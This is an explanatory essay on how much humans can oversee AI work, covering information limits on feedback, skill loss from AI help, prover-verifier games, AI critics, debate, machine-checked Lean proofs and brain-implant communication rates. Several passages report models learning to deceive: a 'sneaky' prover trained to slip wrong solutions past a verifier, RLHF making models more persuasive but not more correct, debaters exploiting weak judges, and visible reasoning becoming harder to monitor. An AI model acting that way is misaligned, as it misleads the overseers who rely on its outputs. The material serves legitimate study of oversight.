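A person's feedback can carry no more information about their wishes than their judgment captures, and no more than their way of expressing that judgment allows. Whichever stage passes on less information therefore sets the upper limit on what the feedback can reveal.

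Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely possibilities for what a developer wants from a feature, so specifying one takes 10 bits. She has thought about it only enough to narrow them down to one of eight equal groups, so her judgment contains 3 bits. If she can only click thumbs up or thumbs down, the model learns at most 1 bit. A text box lets her convey all 3. A brain implant that sends a million bits per second would also convey only 3, because she hasn't decided the rest.

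Cao then derives a minimum error. In the simplest case, where the model must identify which of $M$ equally likely targets the person has in mind and any miss counts as a full error, a total capacity of $C$ bits gives

$$\text{error rate} \ge 1 - \frac{C + 1}{\log_2 M}$$

With 3 bits and 1,024 targets, the model must be wrong at least 60% of the time. In practice it would do much worse, since 3 bits still leave 128 possibilities. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so collecting more labels cannot lower this minimum error. Cao suggests that once a model has absorbed all the useful signal, it will start to fit quirks of the feedback if it keeps training. That could help explain why models learn to flatter the people who rate them.

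The floor is less rigid than it sounds, because on this account a person's mental capacity depends partly on how long they have to think. In Cao's setup, each case has its own target and one piece of feedback. If the developer spends another hour thinking about the same feature and answers ten more questions, her judgment contains more bits and the floor falls.

The inequality alone doesn't show whether judgment or expression limits oversight; someone has to measure both. Cao expects judgment to be the usual bottleneck, citing research on the limits of human reasoning, but leaves measuring the capacities to future work. With a thumbs-up button, expression is narrower than judgment, so a better interface would help.

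Information also flows in a different direction in oversight than in training feedback, because the overseer has to take in the machine's work before she can answer. The same inequality applies to the chain from the work, through her understanding, to her decision. Suppose half of all changes are faulty and she can tell which with 75% accuracy. Each approval or rejection then carries only about 0.19 bits about whether the change is faulty, even if the button transmits her answer perfectly. Only better understanding or more time with the change will raise that figure, since a wider channel for her answers has no effect on it.

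### Better results with less understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the overseer's understanding, treated so far as fixed, shrinks with use of AI. They describe a "capability–comprehension gap", in which people's results improve with AI help while their grasp of the task gets worse.

Lin and colleagues think this happens even to conscientious people, because the work no longer exercises the relevant skills. A developer who writes a password reset has to decide what the code may assume and how it could fail, but one who receives a finished version only has to decide whether it looks plausible. She no longer tests odd cases as she works, and fluent output tempts her to stop checking once an answer sounds right. Nothing seems wrong in routine work, since the AI makes up for the skills she has lost. But when something unusual breaks, she can't reconstruct what the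 system was doing or why. They therefore expect oversight to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below a minimum level, which they call the cognitive integrity threshold.

Experiments support part of this account. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game scored by how many of 64 discs they held at the end. Players with AI help averaged 27.3 discs, and players without it averaged 21.5. When the helped players later played alone, they had no reliable advantage. Those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse without it, so a player's assisted score was a poor guide to what they could do alone. Relying on the AI may have kept people from learning, or weaker players may have relied on it more.

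*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used an AI assistant on mathematical problems did worse and were less persistent once it was gone. The researchers then extended the design to reading comprehension, which depends more on building a mental model. In this version, 104 people answered five questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar and three more without it, while 97 others answered all eight alone.

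These effects appeared within single experiments, whereas Lin and colleagues are concerned with months or years of delegation, which could make the effects worse or give people time to adapt. The sudden collapse is still a hypothesis. They give no measured value for the threshold, which would presumably differ between jobs.

Lin and colleagues would use the interface to slow people down. The system might ask the developer what she expects the code to do before showing it to her, or occasionally have her explain a change without help. They admit that people will answer such prompts mechanically when an employer rewards speed, and that redesigning the interface can't fix that. They don't ask overseers to be able to do everything by hand. A developer can forget a programming language's syntax as long as she knows what must always be true of the program, how it might fail and why it is structured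 as it is. If she can't know even that much, they would narrow her role or make somebody else responsible.

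## The case for changing what people are asked to understand

Supporters of a third view also think comprehension limits oversight, but they would change what the overseer has to understand rather than narrow her role. They expect people to be able to supervise far more work if it reaches them in a form that takes less understanding to check.

Their hope depends on checking being easier than doing. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand can take two dozen trial divisions, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that many methods of "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors, assume such a gap. That gap doesn't always exist. A developer reviewing someone else's code sometimes finds that writing it herself would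 have been quicker, because she has to reconstruct reasons that the code doesn't show. The methods below therefore use AI to prepare the work for the reviewer.

### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, first trained a model in the ordinary way, rewarding it only for getting grade-school mathematics problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions stopped looking like human ones, and people with limited time found them hard to judge.

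The proposed remedy uses two models. A larger one, the prover, writes solutions. A smaller one, the verifier, scores each solution from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the system under review.

Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the known answers to the problems. They then train the prover, randomly assigning it a "helpful" or "sneaky" role for each problem. It earns reward for convincing the verifier of a correct solution in the helpful role and of an incorrect one in the sneaky role. The next round begins by training the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so it gets harder to fool.

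If $v$ is the verifier's score and the second number is 1 when a solution fits the prover's role and 0 when it doesn't, the reward $r$ satisfies

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \ \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \ \text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2$$

Under the first condition, a helpful prover gains nothing by being persuasive but wrong, and the second gives it a reason to be clear as well as right.

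Perfect training would produce completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means no prover of the same type can get a wrong solution accepted. Real models only approach these properties, but over the training rounds the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool.

More surprisingly, people working under time limits also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, even though nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. Writing for a weak machine had made the solutions clearer to humans. But the helpful prover got fewer problems right than a model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". A company that competes on performance would have to accept that loss to get the clearer solutions.

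The same training also made people worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because its mistakes became subtler. So the method produces both a good explainer and a good deceiver, and its users have to be sure which one they are running. The method also needs problems with known answers, which exist for grade-school mathematics but not for questions like whether a password reset suits a bank's customers.

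### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic reads a piece of work and lists possible flaws. The person then checks each flaw instead of searching the whole work. For the password change, a critic might report that a code still works at the exact second it expires. The developer can confirm that in a minute, though she might have needed an hour to find it herself.

AAAI, a major AI conference, tried this on a large scale by adding AI reviews to the human ones for its 2026 meeting, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of those involved. Among committee members and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Authors were split almost evenly on whether the AI had raised important points that the human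 reviews left out. These are opinions about the reviews, so they don't show whether the conference accepted better papers.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 expert scientists assess AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One expert said an AI had found a major issue that none of the human reviewers had noticed. Another thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, but found points in the human reviews that "can only come from years of experience". This fits the division between understanding and judgment, since an AI critic can find an inconsistency in the methods more easily than it can tell whether the experiment was worth doing.

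Reviewers can also rely too heavily on an AI critic. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper with the help of one AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had written their own critiques, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four people and one paper, the narrower spread could be chance. But if the critique caused it, the agreement is weak evidence that the ratings are right, because reviewers who rely on the same critique also share whatever it missed.

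### Debate before a human judge

Debate adds an opponent to catch what a single adviser misses. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a human judge decides which is right. The judge only has to recognise a flaw in an argument when the other side points it out, rather than find it alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 people recruited online. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Each judge first chose between two statements, one true and one false, and gave a confidence level. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for one statement each over three rounds. Each turn was limited to 100 words, so a debate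 was at most 600 words. The judge read it and chose again.

| What the person received | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| A debate, one judge | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| A debate, judges' votes combined | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| A debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The researchers balanced the judges so that about half started with a correct general view of the topic and half with a mistaken one. The judges who read debates still started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than the judges with a single adviser. Debate corrected many of their mistakes, while the single adviser made no detectable difference. But if a judge is right 57.6% of the time and the errors fall evenly on both statements, each verdict carries less than 0.02 bits about which statement is true, compared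 with 0.19 bits for the reviewer who is right 75% of the time.

Voting did better, but each decision takes several people's time. Discussion among judges did not help, as scores went from 63.0% to 62.2% when groups of two to four people discussed a debate for 3 to 10 minutes.

Another group of judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. If debates gave people a real understanding of a subject, they should also help people answer related questions, but this experiment does not settle whether they do.

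The results look better on subjects people already know more about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% on the same task. This is awkward for anyone who wants debate to keep people in the loop, because a company will want to use an AI judge instead if it is faster and more often right. However, Carro and colleagues found that debate did little for most of the AI judges they tried and made some of them less accurate.

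The debaters in both studies had not been trained to win. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved answers to math problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

The gap in ability between the debaters and the judge also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured how often weaker AI systems successfully supervised stronger ones in four games, one of them debate. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate worked better than the other games when the gap in ability was the same, but success fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger. An arrangement that works with this year's models may therefore need replacing next year, even if the judges have not got worse.

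### More convinced without being more accurate

All these methods show people material that an AI has written to be convincing, and people can be convinced by a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how far people's judgment of an answer can differ from its actual correctness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct, and compared answers from before and after this training.

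The training made the model better at persuading people but not at either task. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, but training strengthened whatever won approval, and a hurried judge approves a wrong answer that looks right as readily as a correct one.

People would surely have caught more with an hour per program, but an overseer of fast-working agents is usually short of time, so the study is still a fair warning. More recent studies point the same way, though they don't repeat the experiment. The closest parallel is the single advisers in the two debate studies, where each judge heard one fluent case for one answer and, on average, gained nothing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested other ways to help people judge an AI's answers when they knew it was usually but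 not always right, and concluded that useful help is hard to give. The person has to trust the system in the ordinary case and doubt it in the rare one, and its answers may look the same in both.

Debate does offer some protection. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who read debates were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An institution could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the others for closer review, although only 27.6% of the verdicts were that confident.

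An overseer also cannot rely on reading how the system reached its answer, because a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what it does (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A check that eloquence could not influence would be safer, and mathematics has such a check.

### Proofs that a computer checks

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on.

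A referee who needed a week for each manuscript would take almost fourteen years to read them all. But about 45% came with code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematicians' blog Xena.

A Lean proof consists of a statement, which defines what the author intends to prove, and the steps of the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. It checks the millionth line as strictly as the first, no matter how well the argument is written, and it would reject an argument that worked only because of a wrong sign.

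Certification is assurance that work is correct, which a person can have without understanding the work. Mathematicians already needed this kind of assurance. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which nobody can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians have relied on people they know and journals they trust. A formal proof lets them build on a stranger's theorem.

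Checking a proof by machine can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. The check ran out of memory on the author's own computer and succeeded only on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent. Kernels can also have bugs, and Lean's had one that could have let a false proof through. But the kernel is small, and people can run the same proof through several independent kernels, so this risk is much easier to manage than the risk that a tired referee misses an error.

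### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

The kernel can't tell whether a statement matches what its author meant. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. The Lean version also allows zero, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a solution and the statement is false. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

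A statement that is wrong in the other direction is more dangerous, because it is too easy to prove. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote such a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction between Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 minus 20 equals 0. Karazoupis used this to replace "the two primes add up to the target" with a condition that the primes 3 and 3 meet for every even target from 6 upwards, including 20. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, since its steps were valid. Testing the statement on 20 exposed the trick at once.

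Lean code can also differ from its paper without anyone being dishonest. Xena counts about 38 of 290 OpenAI results whose Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. A reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily think that the computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

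For simple theorems, a person who knows Lean can compare the statement with the paper in minutes, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom, another AI developer, produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, more than five times the length of the diff that Karpathy found useless. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Xena argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

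OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof shows how long this stage can take when it matters. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave its computer-checked proof to a committee of five outside experts to examine before its release. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 3 November 2026) describes the committee's work as checking that the definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The committee did not need to check the steps because a computer had already done so.

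By 25 November they had accepted the proof, but with a correction that only experts could have made. The formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that it had constructed Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault that proof-checking kernels are not designed to detect.

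The committee took weeks, whereas experts have sometimes spent years on long proofs. Certification removed most of the work but left the part that needed the most knowledge, which was noticing when a theorem is too weak. To do that, someone has to know what a strong enough theorem would look like.

### Certified but not understood

People can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why, and this happened before AI wrote proofs. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it using the software Lean. Lean's developers (2026) report that the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze compared Lean to an assistant for finding a way through a thick jungle.

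Douglas and colleagues plan meetings of their group, and later of the wider community, to help people understand the new results. Nobody has to wait for those meetings before using the theorem. In mathematics, then, certification lets work proceed at machine speed, even if people understand the results only later or never.

That works because a theorem stays true. But an overseer also has to predict what the work will do, and a certificate establishes only that the developer's program has certain properties. It doesn't prepare her for failures those properties don't cover.

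### How much of oversight a formal statement can cover

Some software can already be treated the same way as mathematics. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reported in *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved the new code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this method because its central requirement fits in a sentence: expanding a compressed file must give back the original. A person can fully understand that requirement without reading the code.

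This approach suits only part of the password change. The developer could specify that no code works more than ten minutes after the system issues it, that each code works only once, and that a code opens only the account it was meant for. An agent could then prove that its program meets these conditions, however many files it had edited. If she had specified whether she meant "less than" or "less than or equal to", the proof would rule out a mix-up between the two.

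But the conditions wouldn't show that ten minutes was a good choice, or that text messages were a safe way to send codes when thieves can take over phone numbers. They also wouldn't cover anything she hadn't thought to forbid. A program could meet all three and still store every code in a file that any employee can open. She could add a condition about storage, but she would have to think of the danger first, and that is much of a reviewer's job.

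Even less can be formally proved about other kinds of work. If an agent negotiates with a supplier or advises on a medical treatment, a formal rule can cap what it spends or block it from certain records, but no one knows how to write "a fair deal" or "good advice" in a form that a kernel could check. To judge such work, people still have to rely on critics, debates or their own reading, and accept the error rates these methods have shown so far.

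Where formal statements do work, the developer decides before the agent starts what must be true of the code, and she no longer has to approve each change afterwards. A single statement can cover any amount of code, so she has nothing more to read if the agent writes a hundred times as many lines for the same requirements. But she still has to think through a separate set of requirements for each new feature.

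## How many bits per second a person can take in and give out

Even a developer who only writes requirements has to read, think and type. Researchers have measured how fast people do such things for most of a century. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed the measurements and concluded that human behaviour carries roughly 10 bits per second, whatever the task. If they are right, the megabit-per-second implant that Musk hopes for would have about 100,000 times the capacity its owner could use.

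### The typist and the cube solver

Zheng and Meister count only actions that matter for the task. Pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key a millisecond later doesn't, so they treat the millisecond as noise. The information rate is

$$I = H(A) - H(A \mid C)$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of everything the person might do in the next second. $H(A \mid C)$ is the uncertainty left for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. It comes from mistakes and noise, so it is zero for a perfect performance.

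An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. With 5 characters to a word and Shannon's figure of about 1 bit per character,

$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

Typists rely on English being predictable, and they slow down sharply when the letters are random.

The typist's fingers might be the bottleneck. Speech avoids them, yet a comfortable speed for narrating a presentation is 160 words a minute, which is still only about 13 bits per second. Blindfolded speedcubing separates looking from moving altogether. The competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. When Tommy Cherry set a record in 2023, he studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds:

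$$\frac{65}{5.5} \approx 11.8 \text{ bits per second}$$

He then took a little over 7 seconds to solve it. If hands were much slower than perception, the second stage should have taken far longer than the first.

To see whether the need to memorise the cube might have slowed him down, Zheng and Meister looked at a contest in which people memorise a shuffled deck of cards and start recalling it five minutes after first seeing it. The order of a deck contains 226 bits, and the 2018 record holder studied it for 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. Having to remember for minutes instead of seconds evidently didn't lower the rate.

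The estimate for thought without any task is looser because nobody times the thinking precisely. In Twenty Questions, a player takes a few seconds to think of an item. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from about a million, so choosing the item amounts to about 20 bits, or 10 bits per second or less.

### How much the measurements vary

Zheng and Meister's estimates differ by a factor of about ten:

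| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Making fast, aimed arm movements | 10–12 |
| Studying a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
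| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

Part of the variation comes from how the bits are counted. The estimate is 39 bits per second for speaking and 13 for listening, although a listener hears the same words the speaker says. The study that produced the higher figure counted much of the redundancy that a listener can predict, and Zheng and Meister accept that the true rate is lower.

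The reading figure assumes that the eye pauses for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in 7 to 9 letters each time. This figure may be too high. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 bits per second when converted the same way as the typist's speed.

The figure for recognising objects comes from a 1956 experiment in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings at once for half a second. Most could name two. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, it carries about 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. But the participants didn't have to sustain this rate.

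In the experiment, people took in pictures barely faster than text, as measured by what they could name afterwards. This fits poorly with Karpathy's idea of vision as a superhighway.

Several of the other figures come from champions, but the New York Times (2024) reported that 168,000 volunteers in a typing study averaged 51 words a minute, or just over 4 bits per second. Most people could therefore triple their output by talking instead of typing, and they already take in English faster by reading than by listening. The developer needs only a microphone for the talking and a screen for the reading.

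Far more information reaches the senses. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the eye's 6 million cones together could transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve can carry at most 100 million bits per second, and Xie and Alanwar describe a lower estimate, scaled up from guinea pigs, that matches Bostrom's 10 million. Even 10 million is a million times the typist's output.

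### One thought at a time

Zheng and Meister trace much of this gap to a change from parallel to serial processing. In what they call the outer brain, which handles the senses and muscles, millions of cells work side by side. The inner brain, which combines a few selected facts with goals and memories to make decisions, seems to do one thing at a time. When two tasks compete, people have to delay the second. Chess grandmasters consider lines of moves one at a time, although examining several at once would be a great advantage. At a party, people can follow one conversation but not ten at once.

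Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. A developer who could do that might review 1,000 code changes at once, but a faster screen would not enable anyone to think about even two at once.

Serial thinking describes the limit but doesn't fully explain it. The brain doesn't seem to be short of neurons, since a realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 and a fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 for everything it does. Zheng and Meister calculate that the human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for a limited resource, but Meister complained in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that they are "almost comically unspecific"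 about what that resource is.

Zheng and Meister offer two guesses. Brains may have evolved to steer an animal that could be in only one place at a time, and abstract thought may have inherited that design. Or the neurons may be busy switching between tasks, as when a driver looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer and needs different information from each.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so he could just as well use a telephone. The paper argues that he is under an illusion, because a person could do or think any of about a thousand things in the next second, and this feels like being able to do them all at once. But nobody knows what causes the limit, so we can't rule out that an implant could get around it.

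### Bodies, experience and knowledge

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a vastly higher rate. Xie and Alanwar write that he and Pruszynski made the same objection in a published comment, arguing that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

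In *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Neith reports that Meister answers objections of this kind by accepting that the brain could process much more unconsciously. But Meister knows of no proven case in which someone learned or responded much faster that way. Whether recovering from a stumble is such a case depends on how finely one counts involuntary muscle movements. The dispute matters little for reviewing code, because that is a conscious task, and Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. It could matter for someone who relies on trained reflexes to steer a vehicle by hand.

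Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high data rates, objects that people experience much more than they decide. Its founder, Matt Angle, calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. He counts 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, ten times a second:

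$$14 \times \log_2 10 \times 10 \approx 465$$

This treats every position as an independent choice. Someone walking to the door makes far fewer choices, because each position mostly follows from the one before.

Angle's better example is a carnival game in which the player throws a ball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, but the player also sees the animal, feels the ball and enjoys the throw. If a voice named the animal and a robot threw the ball, the player could still make every decision but would lose the fun of playing.

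That is a good reason to build better implants for people who want to see or move again. But an overseer's employer mainly needs her verdict to be right, so a richer experience of the code would help only if it made her verdict more accurate.

A bit rate also counts the choices people make but leaves out the knowledge behind them. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. The number can be short because the listener already has the content. If the developer types "same time-zone bug as in billing", she sends about 30 bits. An agent with the billing code and its history can work out which bug she means and what the fix was. A newcomer who didn't know whether the sentence was true could type it just as fast.

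A low bit rate therefore doesn't show that a person's judgment has little value. An overseer who shares enough context with an agent can direct a lot of work with a few words, which weakens the case for a wider output channel.

Every rate in the table comes from people using their natural bodies. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that these measurements don't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the brain that the body can't express. A brain-computer interface (BCI) could look for that stream directly.

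### How engineers score a BCI

The usual bit rate for a BCI depends on how many options the user has, how often the device picks the right one, and how long each selection takes. With $N$ equally likely options and a probability $P$ of getting the right one, each selection carries

$$B = \log_2 N + P \log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2 \frac{1-P}{N-1}$$

bits, and dividing $B$ by the seconds per selection gives bits per second. The second and third terms are negative and account for errors.

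The P300 speller, a kind of BCI, flashes groups of keys on a screen and detects the brain's response when the wanted key lights up. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* calculates the limits for a 36-key grid. With perfect accuracy, each selection carries 5.17 bits and takes at least 1.5 seconds, or 3 seconds on a more cautious assumption, so the best possible rate is between about 1.7 and 3.4 bits per second. At 90% accuracy, each selection would carry 4.19 bits, which would lower those rates by about a fifth.

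These scores aren't directly comparable with the figures in Zheng and Meister's table. The formula counts each letter as 5.17 bits, as if all 36 keys were equally likely, but a letter in an English sentence carries only about 1 bit.

Neuralink uses a game called Webgrid, in which the user moves a cursor to a marked square and clicks. The score for such a task is roughly

$$B \approx \log_2 N \times \frac{\text{correct clicks} - \text{wrong clicks}}{\text{seconds}}$$

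When a user has to click a target square on a 30-by-30 grid, each correct click counts as about 9.8 bits, so one correct click per second scores nearly 10 bits per second. The computer picks each target at random, so it is fair to count all 9.8 bits. The user only has to reach the target, though, so a high score is good evidence of cursor control but weak evidence of how fast someone could express their own thoughts.

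### The records so far

Cursor control through brain implants has improved a great deal. In a 2017 Stanford study, three paralysed people reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second (Popular Science, *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*). Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, later reached 9.51 on Webgrid (ElonX, *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*). By January 2026, several participants had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people typically achieve with a mouse, and one had exceeded 10 in his first week (Tesla North, *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*, 2026). The company's highest score, 17.1, was set by an employee rather than a patient.

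Implants are thus now roughly as fast as a computer mouse. We would expect this whether the remaining limit lies in the electrodes or in the person, so it doesn't settle whether implants will get much faster. Someone who sustained 100 bits per second with messages of their own choosing would refute Zheng and Meister's prediction.

Devices for writing and speaking match an overseer's work more closely. In 2021 a BCI that decoded imagined handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, and in 2023 a speech BCI reached 62 words a minute. Guinness World Records' *Fastest communication speed using a Brain-Computer Interface* lists 78 words a minute, which a volunteer called Ann achieved in 2022 and researchers published in 2023.

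More recently, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles, used a speech implant from the University of California, Davis, at home almost daily for nearly two years. Particle News' *brain implant lets man with als speak and use a computer independently* reports that he communicated nearly 2 million words in about 3,800 hours, at an average of 56 words a minute and with over 99% of words correct in controlled tests. He can work full time and needs no researchers present, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026). His implant was slower than Ann's record-setting laboratory device, but it is much more useful because he can use it all day without help.

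Another new system decodes attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. One participant typed 110 characters a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Counting 5 characters to a word and 1 bit to a character puts these results on the typist's scale:

| Way of communicating | Speed | Approximate bits per second |
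|---|---|---|
| Handwriting BCI, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Finger-typing BCI, 2026 | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
| Speech BCI in daily home use, 2026 | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Speech BCI, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Speech BCI, record set in 2022 | 78 words a minute | 6.5 |
| Average typing by hand | 51 words a minute | 4.3 |
| Advanced typing by hand | 120 words a minute | 10 |
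| Comfortable narration | 160 words a minute | 13 |

In November 2026, a team in Shanghai announced that its system had decoded speech from a Mandarin-speaking woman with ALS (Inside BCI, *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech*, 2026). It decoded about 80 characters a minute with over 95% accuracy when she tried to speak aloud, and about 110 with over 90% accuracy when she spoke silently. Chinese characters carry more information than English letters, so the table would understate her speed. The results come from only one patient, but they hint that a damaged or tiring body can slow speech even when a device does the decoding.

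Paradromics reports a much higher rate, over 200 bits per second, in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026). The figure comes from a preclinical benchmark, a test done before trials in patients. It measures how much information the device can extract from brain activity, not how fast anyone has communicated with it. The company cautions that the result "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications".

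A device like that can be worth having even if its user puts out only 10 bits per second. Angle compares it to a camera that photographs number plates, which needs high resolution to make the plate readable even though the number takes only a few bytes to send. Better recordings can likewise make a speech implant more accurate without making its user think faster. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant had used the implant to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone.

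### Paralysed users and healthy overseers

Nobody has reported a device that lets a healthy person communicate faster than by speaking. The fastest speech implant in the table let a paralysed user communicate at about half the speed of comfortable narration. The trials do not show how fast a healthy person could communicate with the same hardware, but there is little reason to expect a large gain while speaking into a microphone is faster.

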